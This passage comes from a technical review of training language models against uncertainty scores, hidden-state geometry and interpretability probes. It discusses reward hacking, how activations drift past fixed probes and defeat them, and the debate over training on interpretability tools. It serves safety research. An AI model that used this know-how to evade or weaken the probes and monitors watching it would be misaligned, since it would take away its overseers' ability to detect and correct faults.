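He and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, rewarding agreement with the majority vote makes a model converge on one answer. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the proof, the penalty is relative to the previous step's model, so the effect compounds. With β = 1, an answer that starts at probability 0.40 could rise to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Its probability approaches 1 if it remains the majority answer and each step makes some progress. The model may still reach that answer through different wordings and lines of reasoning, so a spread score such as EigenScore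 might not fall to its minimum.

A penalty for diverging from the original model would eventually stop this process, but it would have to be strong. With β = 0.1, the factor is already about 22,000.

He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. They also found that training on a problem where the favoured answer was mostly wrong could correct the model's answer to a different problem. However, they tested this on two problems whose answers had also become correct when the model trained on them directly, so the model was probably already close to getting them right.

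Sharpening explains the early gains but not why accuracy can fall to zero. In the example, accuracy would level off at 60%. Lu and colleagues propose an explanation for the fall, using a simplified model with three possible responses to one question. Response B is wrong, has low certainty and starts with a probability of 0.80. Response C is right, has medium certainty and starts at 0.19. Response W is wrong, has high certainty and starts at 0.01. Training multiplies these probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), respectively, and rescales them to add up to 1, where θ grows as training goes on.

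The table's last column gives the AUROC of certainty as an error detector, which here equals the share of wrong responses that are B rather than W.

| θ | B (wrong, low certainty) | C (right) | W (wrong, high certainty) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

At first, training moves probability from B to C, and accuracy rises. Once B is rare, training mostly moves probability from C to W, a response so uncommon at the start that it hardly affected the detector's AUROC. The detector is almost perfect at the start, no better than chance when accuracy peaks, and almost exactly backwards by the end.

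It isn't a coincidence that accuracy peaks when the detector reaches chance. Suppose each possible answer y to a question has a fixed reward r(y), and training multiplies its original probability by e^(θ r(y)), where θ = 1/β. This is the best model under a KL penalty relative to the original. If P is the probability of a right answer, then

dP/dθ = P(1 − P) × (average reward of right answers − average reward of wrong answers).

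Accuracy therefore rises only while right answers have a higher average reward than wrong ones. If accuracy peaks below 100%, the two averages are equal at the peak, and the signal's ability to separate right from wrong answers to that question is gone or nearly gone. Stopping training earlier would preserve some of that ability. If the highest-scoring answer is right, accuracy can rise to 100%.

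Real training differs from this. Self-certainty changes as the model changes, and the model uses the same weights for every question. A score could also stop ranking answers to the same question while still separating easy questions from hard ones, which is mostly what a spread score does.

### Latent geometric clustering

Latent-GRPO replaces confidence with the position of an answer's hidden state among those of the other answers. For each problem, Zhang and colleagues compute the reward in these steps:

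1. The model writes eight answers. The method takes the last-layer hidden state of each answer's final token and scales it to length 1.
2. It averages the eight vectors and scales the result to length 1, which gives a first estimate of the centre.
3. It measures each answer's distance d to the centre and gives the answer a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the eight distances. Answers far from the centre get very little weight.
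4. It recomputes the centre with these weights and repeats the process, five times in total.
5. It converts the final distances to rewards so that the nearest answer gets 1 and the farthest gets 0.

The distances that motivated the method, 0.249 for correct solutions and 1.029 for incorrect ones, come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the vectors also had length 1, these distances correspond to cosines with the centre of about 0.97 and 0.47. But the 1,000 solutions appear to be attempts at a single problem, and 913 were correct while only 34 were incorrect, so the centre has to lie among the correct ones. The result therefore shows that correct solutions are close together, but not that the centre will be correct on a harder problem.

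Suppose five of eight answers contain the same mistake and the other three are right. Answers in the same group have identical hidden-state vectors, and the two groups' vectors are perpendicular. The centre then settles close to the wrong group's vector, with a cosine above 0.99, so the five wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0. On a problem like this, the method works like majority voting with hidden states and would reinforce the mistake.

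The last step still assigns rewards from 0 to 1 when eight correct answers all lie between 0.20 and 0.21 from the centre, so training keeps favouring the more typical ones even though there is nothing to correct.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rewards with GPT-4o's grades for groups of eight answers. The most central answer matched GPT-4o's top choice up to 85% of the time, and the rank correlation reached 0.93 in the best group. They then trained three Qwen3 models with rewards from GPT-4o's verdicts, an answer key, or the geometry. The table shows accuracy in that order.

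| Model | GSM8K: GPT-4o, key, geometry | MATH: GPT-4o, key, geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.5%, 58.4%, 61.3% | 52.9%, 55.6%, 58.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.2%, 71.6%, 73.9% | 65.8%, 42.1%, 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1%, 79.9%, 82.3% | 77.4%, 62.6%, 77.5% |

The geometric reward did best in every case, but the comparison has problems. The answer-key run on MATH scored lower for Qwen3-1.7B than for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests something went wrong with that baseline. The comparison also leaves out the models' accuracy before training. Lu and colleagues measured 88% on GSM8K for Qwen3-1.7B without further training, higher than all three trained versions in this comparison, although their prompts and settings were different.

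A separate test does compare the trained models with the originals. After training on a mixture of datasets with the geometric reward, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 39.5% to 37.2% for the smallest model, but rose from 59.1% to 61.6% and from 78.5% to 81.9% for the two larger ones. So the method can probably help larger models, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

Unlike the self-certainty runs, these runs didn't collapse. They covered 4,000 to 9,000 groups of answers, while Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy reached zero after about 5,000 in Lu and colleagues' experiment. This is some evidence that the geometric reward is more stable, but these runs also used a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which may account for part of the difference.

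Zhang and colleagues point out that recomputing the centre for every group lets the reward adapt as the model's hidden states shift. But they don't report how far correct and incorrect answers lie from the centre after training, or how well the rewards then agreed with GPT-4o. Higher accuracy doesn't show that distance still separates correct answers from incorrect ones, because the remaining errors could mostly be ones the model repeats, and those lie near the centre.

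### Pulling correct answers together

Hidden-Align, the loss term from *Right Makes Might*, uses an answer key and pulls together only the correct answers, so it avoids rewarding a wrong consensus. When Wang and colleagues added it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 41.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% for Qwen3-4B, and from 60.3% to 65.7% for Qwen3-14B.

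They also tried other loss terms on the 4-billion-parameter model, with the same weight of 0.001 and at the same position, just before the final answer begins. The table shows average accuracy on four of the benchmarks.

| Extra loss term | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Pull correct answers together | 49.7% |
| Pull all answers together | 42.6% |
| Push correct and incorrect answers apart | 41.2% |
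| Push incorrect answers apart from each other | 44.4% |
| Push all answers apart | 45.3% |

Reducing the spread of all the answers hardly changed accuracy, and increasing it helped more, so the benefit didn't come from low spread itself. These differences are uncertain, because each of the four benchmarks has only 30 to 45 questions and the researchers report the best checkpoint of each run.

Before any training, the hidden states of correct answers at this position were more similar to each other than to those of incorrect answers. At the last token of the response, the distributions overlapped and showed no useful structure. This seems to conflict with Latent-GRPO, which uses the last token and found the clearest results there. The two studies used different problems, and Wang and colleagues measured a base model while Zhang and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. A model trained to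 end its responses in a fixed format may carry different information at the last token. Whatever the reason for the conflict, a separation at that token in one model may be absent in another.

Ordinary training also changed this geometry. In the DAPO run without the extra term, correct answers first moved somewhat closer together, then abruptly moved apart around steps 400 to 500. A detector whose threshold was set from their spread early in the run could therefore have raised many false alarms later.

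Wang and colleagues don't report whether correct and incorrect answers remained distinguishable after training with Hidden-Align. The training could improve a spread detector if it pulls only correct answers closer together, or weaken it if it also pulls wrong answers together. One of their examples, a competition problem, suggests the better outcome. The DAPO model gave the right answer in 11 of 32 attempts and the same wrong answer, 291, in eight. After training with Hidden-Align, 26 attempts were right and the wrong answers were scattered, which makes them errors that sampling methods can find.

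### Rewards from frozen readouts

In the next two methods, the geometric signal comes from a readout that stays fixed while the language model trains. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden space of a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people prefer. This reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector and learns to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences.

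They record these vectors for responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ. A new response with vector s then has the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

D is a distance measured in units of the usual variation in each direction. If the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, moving 5 units gives a distance of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts a multiple of D from the reward, so unusual responses score lower.

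The penalty targets reward hacking rather than false answers. Reward hacking is when a model gets high rewards for responses that people wouldn't prefer, such as excessively cautious ones. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were much farther from the mean than other responses.

Miao and colleagues also estimate how severe reward hacking is from the share of responses with an unusually large D. If the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a known distribution, so one can flag responses whose D² is above a threshold it would exceed only 1% of the time. The threshold is frozen, but the penalty trains the model to keep D small, so the share of flagged responses could fall because hacking has become rarer or because the remaining cases look more typical.

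As a separate check, GPT-4 compared whole responses. For Llama-2-7B on harmlessness prompts, the version trained with the penalty won 39% of comparisons against the version without it and lost 16%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 28% and lost 24%. The penalty therefore seems to have improved the responses, especially on harmlessness prompts. The evidence that distance marks reward hacking motivated the penalty, so it doesn't show that distance still marks reward hacking in models trained to reduce that distance.

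*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to question answering from retrieved documents. One part of the system plans the query, another selects the evidence and a third writes the answer. All three share one frozen model, but each has its own LoRA adapters. The signal comes from the length of the vector that each attention head outputs, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

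To choose the heads, they used pairs of true and false answers to the same TruthfulQA question and kept the heads whose vectors were consistently longer, or consistently shorter, for the true answer. A small network, the critic, turns these lengths into a risk H between 0 and 1. After this one round of training the critic stays frozen, and the reward for all three parts is

R = α × F1 − λH,

where F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, and α and λ are constants. The overlap term rewards correct content, and the risk term is meant to discourage unsupported additions.

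On RAGTruth, the share of answers with claims that the documents don't support was lower than for the strongest earlier multi-part system, by 10.7 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 5.6 with Llama-3-8B and 3.3 with Llama-2-13B. This is encouraging because the critic learned from common misconceptions, a different kind of error, and because the outcome measure isn't the critic's own score. But the two systems may differ in more than the reward, so this comparison alone can't show how much the critic contributed. It also can't show whether the critic still recognises the remaining unsupported claims.

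Jia and colleagues argue that freezing the shared model and the critic keeps the features stable. This is fully true only if the frozen model computes the critic's features without the answer writer's adapter. If the adapter is active, training can change the head outputs, and therefore the risk score, for the same text. Even with fully frozen features, the model can learn to write text that scores well for reasons other than being true.

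### Training for more detectable uncertainty

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes training a model to make its uncertainty easier to detect instead of lowering it. More varied answers could expose errors that the model would otherwise repeat.

The variety has to increase selectively, though, on errors and not on right answers. In the earlier example, 150 scattered errors score 2 on average, while 50 self-consistent errors and 800 right answers score 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.82. If training raises only the self-consistent errors to 2, the AUROC rises to 0.92. If it raises both the self-consistent errors and the right answers to 1, the AUROC falls to 0.70, because many right answers now look doubtful. A higher average spread therefore doesn't show that the detector is better, nor does a lower one show that the model is more reliable.

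### The missing test of a spectral score

No published experiment appears to penalise EigenScore, or a similar spectral score of hidden states, during training and then test whether it still detects errors. The closest is probably the Hidden-Align variant that trained the model to pull all sampled answers together, whether or not they were correct. Wang and colleagues tested only its effect on accuracy. It also used the average cosine at the last layer, which may respond differently from a log determinant at a middle layer.

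EigenScore can't serve directly as a reward in GRPO. It gives one number for the whole group of answers, so every answer would get the same reward, and subtracting the group average would leave zero. A developer would have to divide the score among the answers. One natural way is to compare the log determinant with and without answer i:

cᵢ = ln det(Σ + αI) − ln det(Σ₋ᵢ + αI),

where Σ₋ᵢ is the matrix for the other answers. When α is small, cᵢ is roughly the logarithm of the squared distance between answer i's vector and the space that the other vectors span. The reward would be −cᵢ, which is higher for answers that resemble the rest.

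For two answers with vectors of length 1 and α = 0.001, this reward is about 0 if the vectors are perpendicular, 1.7 if their cosine is 0.9, and 6.2 if they are identical. Replacing a reworded answer with an exact copy therefore raises the reward much more than replacing a different answer with a reworded one. We expect this training to favour short answers in a fixed wording, because these are easiest to repeat exactly. The score would then fall for both right and wrong answers, much as certainty rose for both in the programming study.

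Effective rank would similarly have to be divided among answers. Unlike EigenScore, it would not give the model an incentive to shrink all its hidden states if used as a loss term, but the model could still lower it by stretching or shifting them. Rewarding higher effective rank could instead favour varied answers even to questions the model can already answer reliably.

A direct test should start two training runs of equal length from the same model, one that penalises the spectral score and one that uses only an answer key. At several points during training, the researchers would label new answers independently and measure the score's AUROC, along with its recall and false alarms at the original threshold. They would also need to report answer length and the share of exact repeats. To separate changes in the hidden states from changes in the text, they would run saved answers through each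 model, as in the experiment proposed for ordinary fine-tuning.

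## What happens when a model is trained against a learned probe?

Researchers have trained models on a probe's score and then checked whether the probe still works, a test that is missing for spectral scores. When the gradient passes through a fixed probe, the probe's threshold can fail within 50 training steps, although a newly fitted probe usually works about as well as before. Probes that supplied rewards from a frozen copy of the model still ranked responses well after training. But most of these runs were short, and much of the evidence concerns harmful or toxic text rather than wrong answers.

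| Design | Pressure | Activations that the probe uses | Probe during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features as Rewards | reward | a frozen copy's | fixed |
| Probe-guided fine-tuning | gradient | the trained model's | fixed or refit |
| Toxicity, preference pairs | choice of training pairs | the original model's | fixed |
| Toxicity, supervised | gradient | the trained model's | fixed |

### Hallucination probes as rewards

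Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled each claim as supported or hallucinated. Much of the appeal of using probes is their lower cost. Grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini as well would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for probes.

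The system has two monitoring probes and two reward probes. One monitoring probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer, and the other estimates the chance that each is false. When that estimate is high, the model gets a separate prompt in which it can keep, retract or correct the claim. The reward probes then score its response, one for retractions and one for corrections. Training rewarded high scores from the reward probes and never used the monitoring probes' scores as a reward.

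The reward multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for whether the response is legible and one for whether it is on topic. A garbled response therefore gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations when the system uses the reward probes to choose the best of 32 responses to each doubtful claim. If the original model would have made 100 false claims, the trained model makes 10 fewer to begin with. Another 35 disappear because the model writes more accurately after the system inserts corrections into the answer. The corrections and retractions themselves resolve 13 more, leaving 42.

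Only the first ten points are an improvement in the model's unaided writing. The original model achieved a total reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in the answer, so about half of the headline figure required no training.

The ten points don't seem to come from the model saying less. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time in 1,000 blind comparisons. When the system placed corrections in the answers, claims per answer fell to 59.1, which may explain a little of the 35 points. Gemini supplied the probes' labels and did the final evaluation, so the probes could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation revealing them.

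Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes survived training by using them to choose the best of 32 responses, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were nearly the same. This is good evidence that the probes' ranking of the top responses survived, at least in the one run they tested. It doesn't show that the scores stayed on the same scale, because choosing the best response doesn't require a threshold. These probes also judge how well the model repaired a claim, which is a different task from finding the false claim.

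The monitoring probes had that task. On the trained model's activations, 85% of the claims they flagged at a threshold of 0.7 were false, and they caught 56% of the false claims. Without corrections in the answer, the figures were 88% and 61%. The probes still worked, but Prasad and colleagues give no matching figures for the original model, so we can't tell whether training weakened them. An earlier AUROC of 0.94 is a poor comparison because it was measured on the original model's activations, using claims that Gemini had already located.

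### Gradients through a fixed probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes the probe's score in the loss. The researchers wanted to reduce harmful responses from a Mistral 7B model with little safety training and a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal behaviour they had removed. In another experiment, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to be more honest.

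A linear probe gives the hidden state h of each token the score z = w·h + b, and a positive score indicates harmful or dishonest text. At each step, the model writes new responses and training minimises

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β × KL,

where T is the number of tokens, k runs over the probes, and β sets the strength of a KL penalty. With one probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The KL term discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary, harmless prompts.

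When the probe stayed fixed, the activations shifted past its boundary and the probe's part of the loss fell to zero. But the models still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which grades how much a response helps with a harmful request.

The loss helps explain the shift because it pushes every token that still adds to it in the same direction, against w, whether the text is harmful or not. Suppose harmful tokens score 1 on average and harmless ones −1. If every score falls by 3, the averages become −2 and −4. The gap is still 2, but both averages are now low enough for the loss to be zero.

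This resembles the earlier example in which every score falls by the same amount. The old probe might therefore still have ranked examples much as it did before, and a new threshold might have been enough to fix it. The study instead fitted new probes, which reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

The runs with fixed probes also show a limit of KL penalties. Scores on general benchmarks stayed fairly constant, but the penalty, which applies to outputs, did not prevent the activations from changing enough to disable the probe.

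### Refitting the probe during training

In other runs, the researchers continued training the probe after every update to the model. They reran the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts through the current model and fitted the probe to the new activations, which required no new labels. In the example, refitting moves the boundary down by 3 and the loss returns, so shifting all the activations together no longer lowers it.

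With updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially, and the probe's weights ended up as much as 90° from where they started. A rotation this large doesn't necessarily mean that the model's activations were reorganised, because many different directions can separate the same two classes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* found that ten toxicity probes trained on different samples from the same unchanged model had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 76°.

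The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked what it believes and then pressured to say otherwise. The original Qwen3-14B scored 0.47. Training raised this to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with sixteen non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers evaluated many checkpoints on the same 100 prompts and reported the best one that kept at least 95% of the model's benchmark performance.

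An honest answer on MASK can also be wrong, because the benchmark compares what the model says under pressure with what it says it believes. In one example, the trained model declined to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. Its answer counted as honest, but it said the Wankel *T. rex* skeleton was discovered in 2000 rather than 1988. Better scores on MASK therefore don't show that a model hallucinates less.

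New linear probes could still separate the classes after training. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for each model.

| Model and property | Original model | Trained with one probe | Trained with sixteen non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The AUROC depends heavily on the texts. On examples from MASK, new probes reached only 0.73 even for the original Qwen3-14B, and 0.72 and 0.69 for the trained versions. So the 0.99 comes from a set of instructed lies that is much easier to classify, and the probes' poor performance on MASK was mostly present before training.

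This test also used texts from existing datasets, not the trained models' own answers. It shows that a trained model still represents harmful and harmless text differently when someone else wrote the text. Monitoring is harder because it requires finding the harmful or dishonest responses that the model still produces after training has removed the easier cases.

One example suggests that the new probes partly respond to topic. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a harmless recipe for a dish it called a "bomb", but a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. It could also mean that the probe reacts to alarming words, which training puts little pressure on the model to change.

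The harmfulness training also had side effects. The selected models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. More often, they changed the subject to something benign or gave answers that looked helpful but had no usable content. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, was disrupted text such as repeated phrases or broken lists, so some of the improvement came from responses that no longer made sense. Answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent.

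A probe penalty discourages unwanted content but doesn't specify what makes a response good. A model trained against a hallucination probe could therefore avoid the penalty by making no claims, since a text without claims contains no false ones. Prasad and colleagues' ratings for legibility and relevance guard against this, and their count of claims per answer helps show whether it happened.

### Preference pairs and supervised fine-tuning

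The toxicity study compared two ways of using a probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained model. The prompts were toxic comments from an online forum, and a separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or non-toxic.

In the first method, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt. The researchers used the probe to select the least toxic as the preferred response and the most toxic as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Because the pairs were chosen before training began, no gradient passed through the probe, and changes in the model's activations couldn't affect the selection. For comparison, the researchers also used the text classifier to select the pairs.

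The second method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a fixed probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, so gradient descent pushed the model to lower that estimate. The method is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

The table shows the share of toxic responses, followed by AUROCs for three kinds of probe. Held-out probes come from the original model but were not used in training, and retrained probes use the trained model's activations. Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic.

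| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

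Surprisingly, the probes worked worse after DPO based on the text classifier than after DPO based on the probes themselves. The study suggests that because DPO has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, choosing the pairs with a probe favors preserving the features that the probe uses.

The lower AUROC has a simpler explanation. The same text classifier chose the training pairs and labelled the test responses, so training would mostly have removed the responses it scored as clearly toxic. The toxic responses that remained were probably borderline, and so harder for any detector to classify. This would lower the AUROC even if the model represented toxicity exactly as before.

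Chance could also explain part of the difference. The study measured toxicity on 100 responses in a single run, so a rate of 11% means only 11 toxic responses. If the AUROCs came from a sample of similar size, the two low figures would have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09.

With supervised fine-tuning, the penalty lowered the AUROC of the probe used in training only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94, and retraining the probe brought it back to 0.97. The researchers think the scores fell but mostly kept their order, much as in the harmfulness experiment. The penalty also barely changed the model's behaviour, reducing toxic responses only from 38% to 35%, so this is weak evidence that probes survive gradient pressure.

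### What each safeguard protects

These designs use three safeguards: frozen copies, refitting and limits on drift. They protect against different failures, so one can't replace another.

A frozen copy prevents the model from raising its reward by changing its activations, but it doesn't help when the probe is wrong about a text. If the probe gives high scores to confident corrections, for example, training will make such corrections more frequent, including false ones. A frozen copy also doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on the trained model's own activations, which reinforcement learning changes as a side effect. A developer can avoid that problem by continuing to run the probe on the frozen copy after training, but this requires storing and running a second model.

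Refitting the probe puts the boundary back between the two classes after the activations have moved, but the new probe can only be as good as the labelled texts it is fitted on. Reusing old texts saves labelling work, but they may not represent how the trained model writes, for example if its responses have become longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes that averaged over all tokens or used only the last one were very sensitive to response length, and became unreliable as responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, which they found more robust to length.

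A KL penalty mainly protects the model's other abilities. It keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's, which discourages garbled text on the prompts it covers. It protects the probe much less, as the runs with fixed probes showed. A penalty on changes in the activations would protect the probe more directly, though it might also block useful learning.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire study, supports the distinction between moving activations and changing text. It found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. In an experiment on reward hacking, training with a gradient through the score suppressed the hacking but substantially weakened the original probe. A refitted linear probe worked again.

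Fel and colleagues also used the harmfulness experiment to compare updated probes with a reward from a frozen copy of the model. The reward used a fixed direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless text. At the same level of general performance, training with the frozen copy produced less harmful models, and harmfulness was easier to monitor afterwards. So when gradients pass through a probe, updating it is much better than leaving it fixed, but removing the gradient may be better still.

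How often the probe needs refitting depends on how fast the model changes. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every land bird had a land background and every water bird a water background. They penalised the classifier for relying on the direction that represented the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the model came to represent the background along a different one. When they recomputed it every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

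### The dispute over training on internals

Researchers have also shown that models can learn to evade the probes used to train them. Because of this risk, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in March 2025 that developers should never train on interpretability tools, and called doing so "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes quotes and endorses this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

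Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's final output, the method that produced it, and the tools people use to examine that method. He argues that developers can train on the output but should not train on the tools' results, because they need the tools to detect when something has gone wrong. Training on those results teaches the model to defeat the tools, so developers can no longer see its reasoning when they most need to. In effect, he wants to treat interpretability as a test set, which stops being useful once it becomes training data.

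The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that people should study these methods before ruling them out, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* endorses this view. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that output is a proxy too. He adds that some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify through activations. He also questions whether interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the test set that Mowshowitz wants to protect. He doesn't claim that these methods are ready for the most capable models.

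Mowshowitz and Nanda disagree partly about what training breaks. Mowshowitz treats interpretability as one resource that training uses up, while Nanda thinks training may break one tool and leave others working. The results so far are closer to Nanda's view, since new probes usually recovered the property after the old threshold had failed. But a new linear probe is very similar to the old one, so its success doesn't show that a quite different tool would have stayed reliable under stronger training, or that someone would know when to refit.

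In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Fast tools such as probes would be used many times during training, and slower, more thorough ones would be used to check the finished model. Goodfire acknowledges that the separation is limited if all the tools depend on the same assumptions about how models represent things. Goodfire has a stake in the answer because it develops these training methods, and its own researchers produced much of the favourable evidence.

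Researchers also disagree about refitting probes during training. Nanda worries more about refitted probes than fixed ones. A fixed probe may fail, but someone can probably fit a new one after training. Repeated refitting pushes the model to become hard to probe at all, so a new probe could fail too.

The harmfulness experiment gives this worry limited support. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every update, some later layers became harder to probe, but the best layer still gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. However, the training lasted only 50 steps of 16 prompts each, or about 800 responses, and developers can train on far more. Training against refitted probes didn't quickly destroy the information in these runs, but they don't show whether longer training would.

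Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's objection for straightforward training of language models, but makes an exception for systems in which the reward doesn't directly change the part that the tool examines. He has in mind a brain-like design with separate systems for beliefs and desires. A frozen copy partly meets his condition, because training never changes the activations that determine the reward. Byrnes adds that the model could still happen to produce behaviour that the tool misjudges, and the reward would then reinforce that behaviour.

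### Spectral scores without labels to refit

A hallucination probe is trained on labels for truth, so a model can lower a perfect probe's score only by making fewer false claims. EigenScore measures how much a model's answers to the same question disagree, so the model can also lower it by repeating the same wrong answer. None of the safeguards for probes prevents this, because the score can be low even when the activations accurately represent the answers.

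A fixed formula also mostly can't be refitted, because it has no weights to update. Someone could train a classifier on the eigenvalues using labelled answers, as LapEigvals does with attention, but this would be a learned probe and would lose the main advantage of an unsupervised score.

An operator can adjust the threshold without labels by flagging a fixed share of answers. In the earlier example with 200 wrong answers in 1,000, the alarm flagged 336 answers, and 46% of them were wrong. If every score falls by 1, flagging the 336 highest scores catches the same errors as before. If training instead halves the number of errors and leaves the score distributions for right and wrong answers unchanged, flagging 336 answers would catch about 82 of the 100 errors, and only 24% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Without labels, the operator can't tell which of these changes happened.

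A frozen copy is easier to adapt. It could process the trained model's sampled answers and compute EigenScore from its own activations, so shrinking, stretching or shifting the trained model's hidden states would not affect the score. The trained model could still lower the score by writing shorter or more uniform answers, so rewards based on EigenScore would need a separate check for correctness, similar to Prasad and colleagues' checks for legibility and relevance.

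Spectral scores may have one advantage over linear probes, depending on how training changes the activations. In an example from Fel and colleagues, an erasure method made the bird classifier's average activation the same for land and water backgrounds. A refitted linear probe then had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the background, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. The information remained in how the activations varied around their average.

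Whether a spectral score can recover such information depends on how the variation in activations differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose right and wrong answers have the same average activation, but wrong answers vary twice as much in every direction. A linear probe fails, but a score based on spread could work. Now suppose instead that right answers have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and wrong answers have the reverse. A non-linear probe can separate them, but both sets have eigenvalues 4 and 1, so a formula based on eigenvalues alone gives them the same score. The difference in Fel and colleagues' example was also in the orientation of the variation. The formulas ignore orientation, so rotating the activations doesn't change the scores, but they also can't use any information the orientation contains.

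Training against a probe could also change a spectral score that the training did not target. In the harmfulness runs with a fixed probe, activations for all kinds of text shifted in the same direction at layer 19 of 32, close to the middle layers that EigenScore uses. A shared shift changes both EigenScore and effective rank, so a developer who trains against a harmfulness probe would need to recheck the threshold of an uncertainty monitor at a nearby layer.
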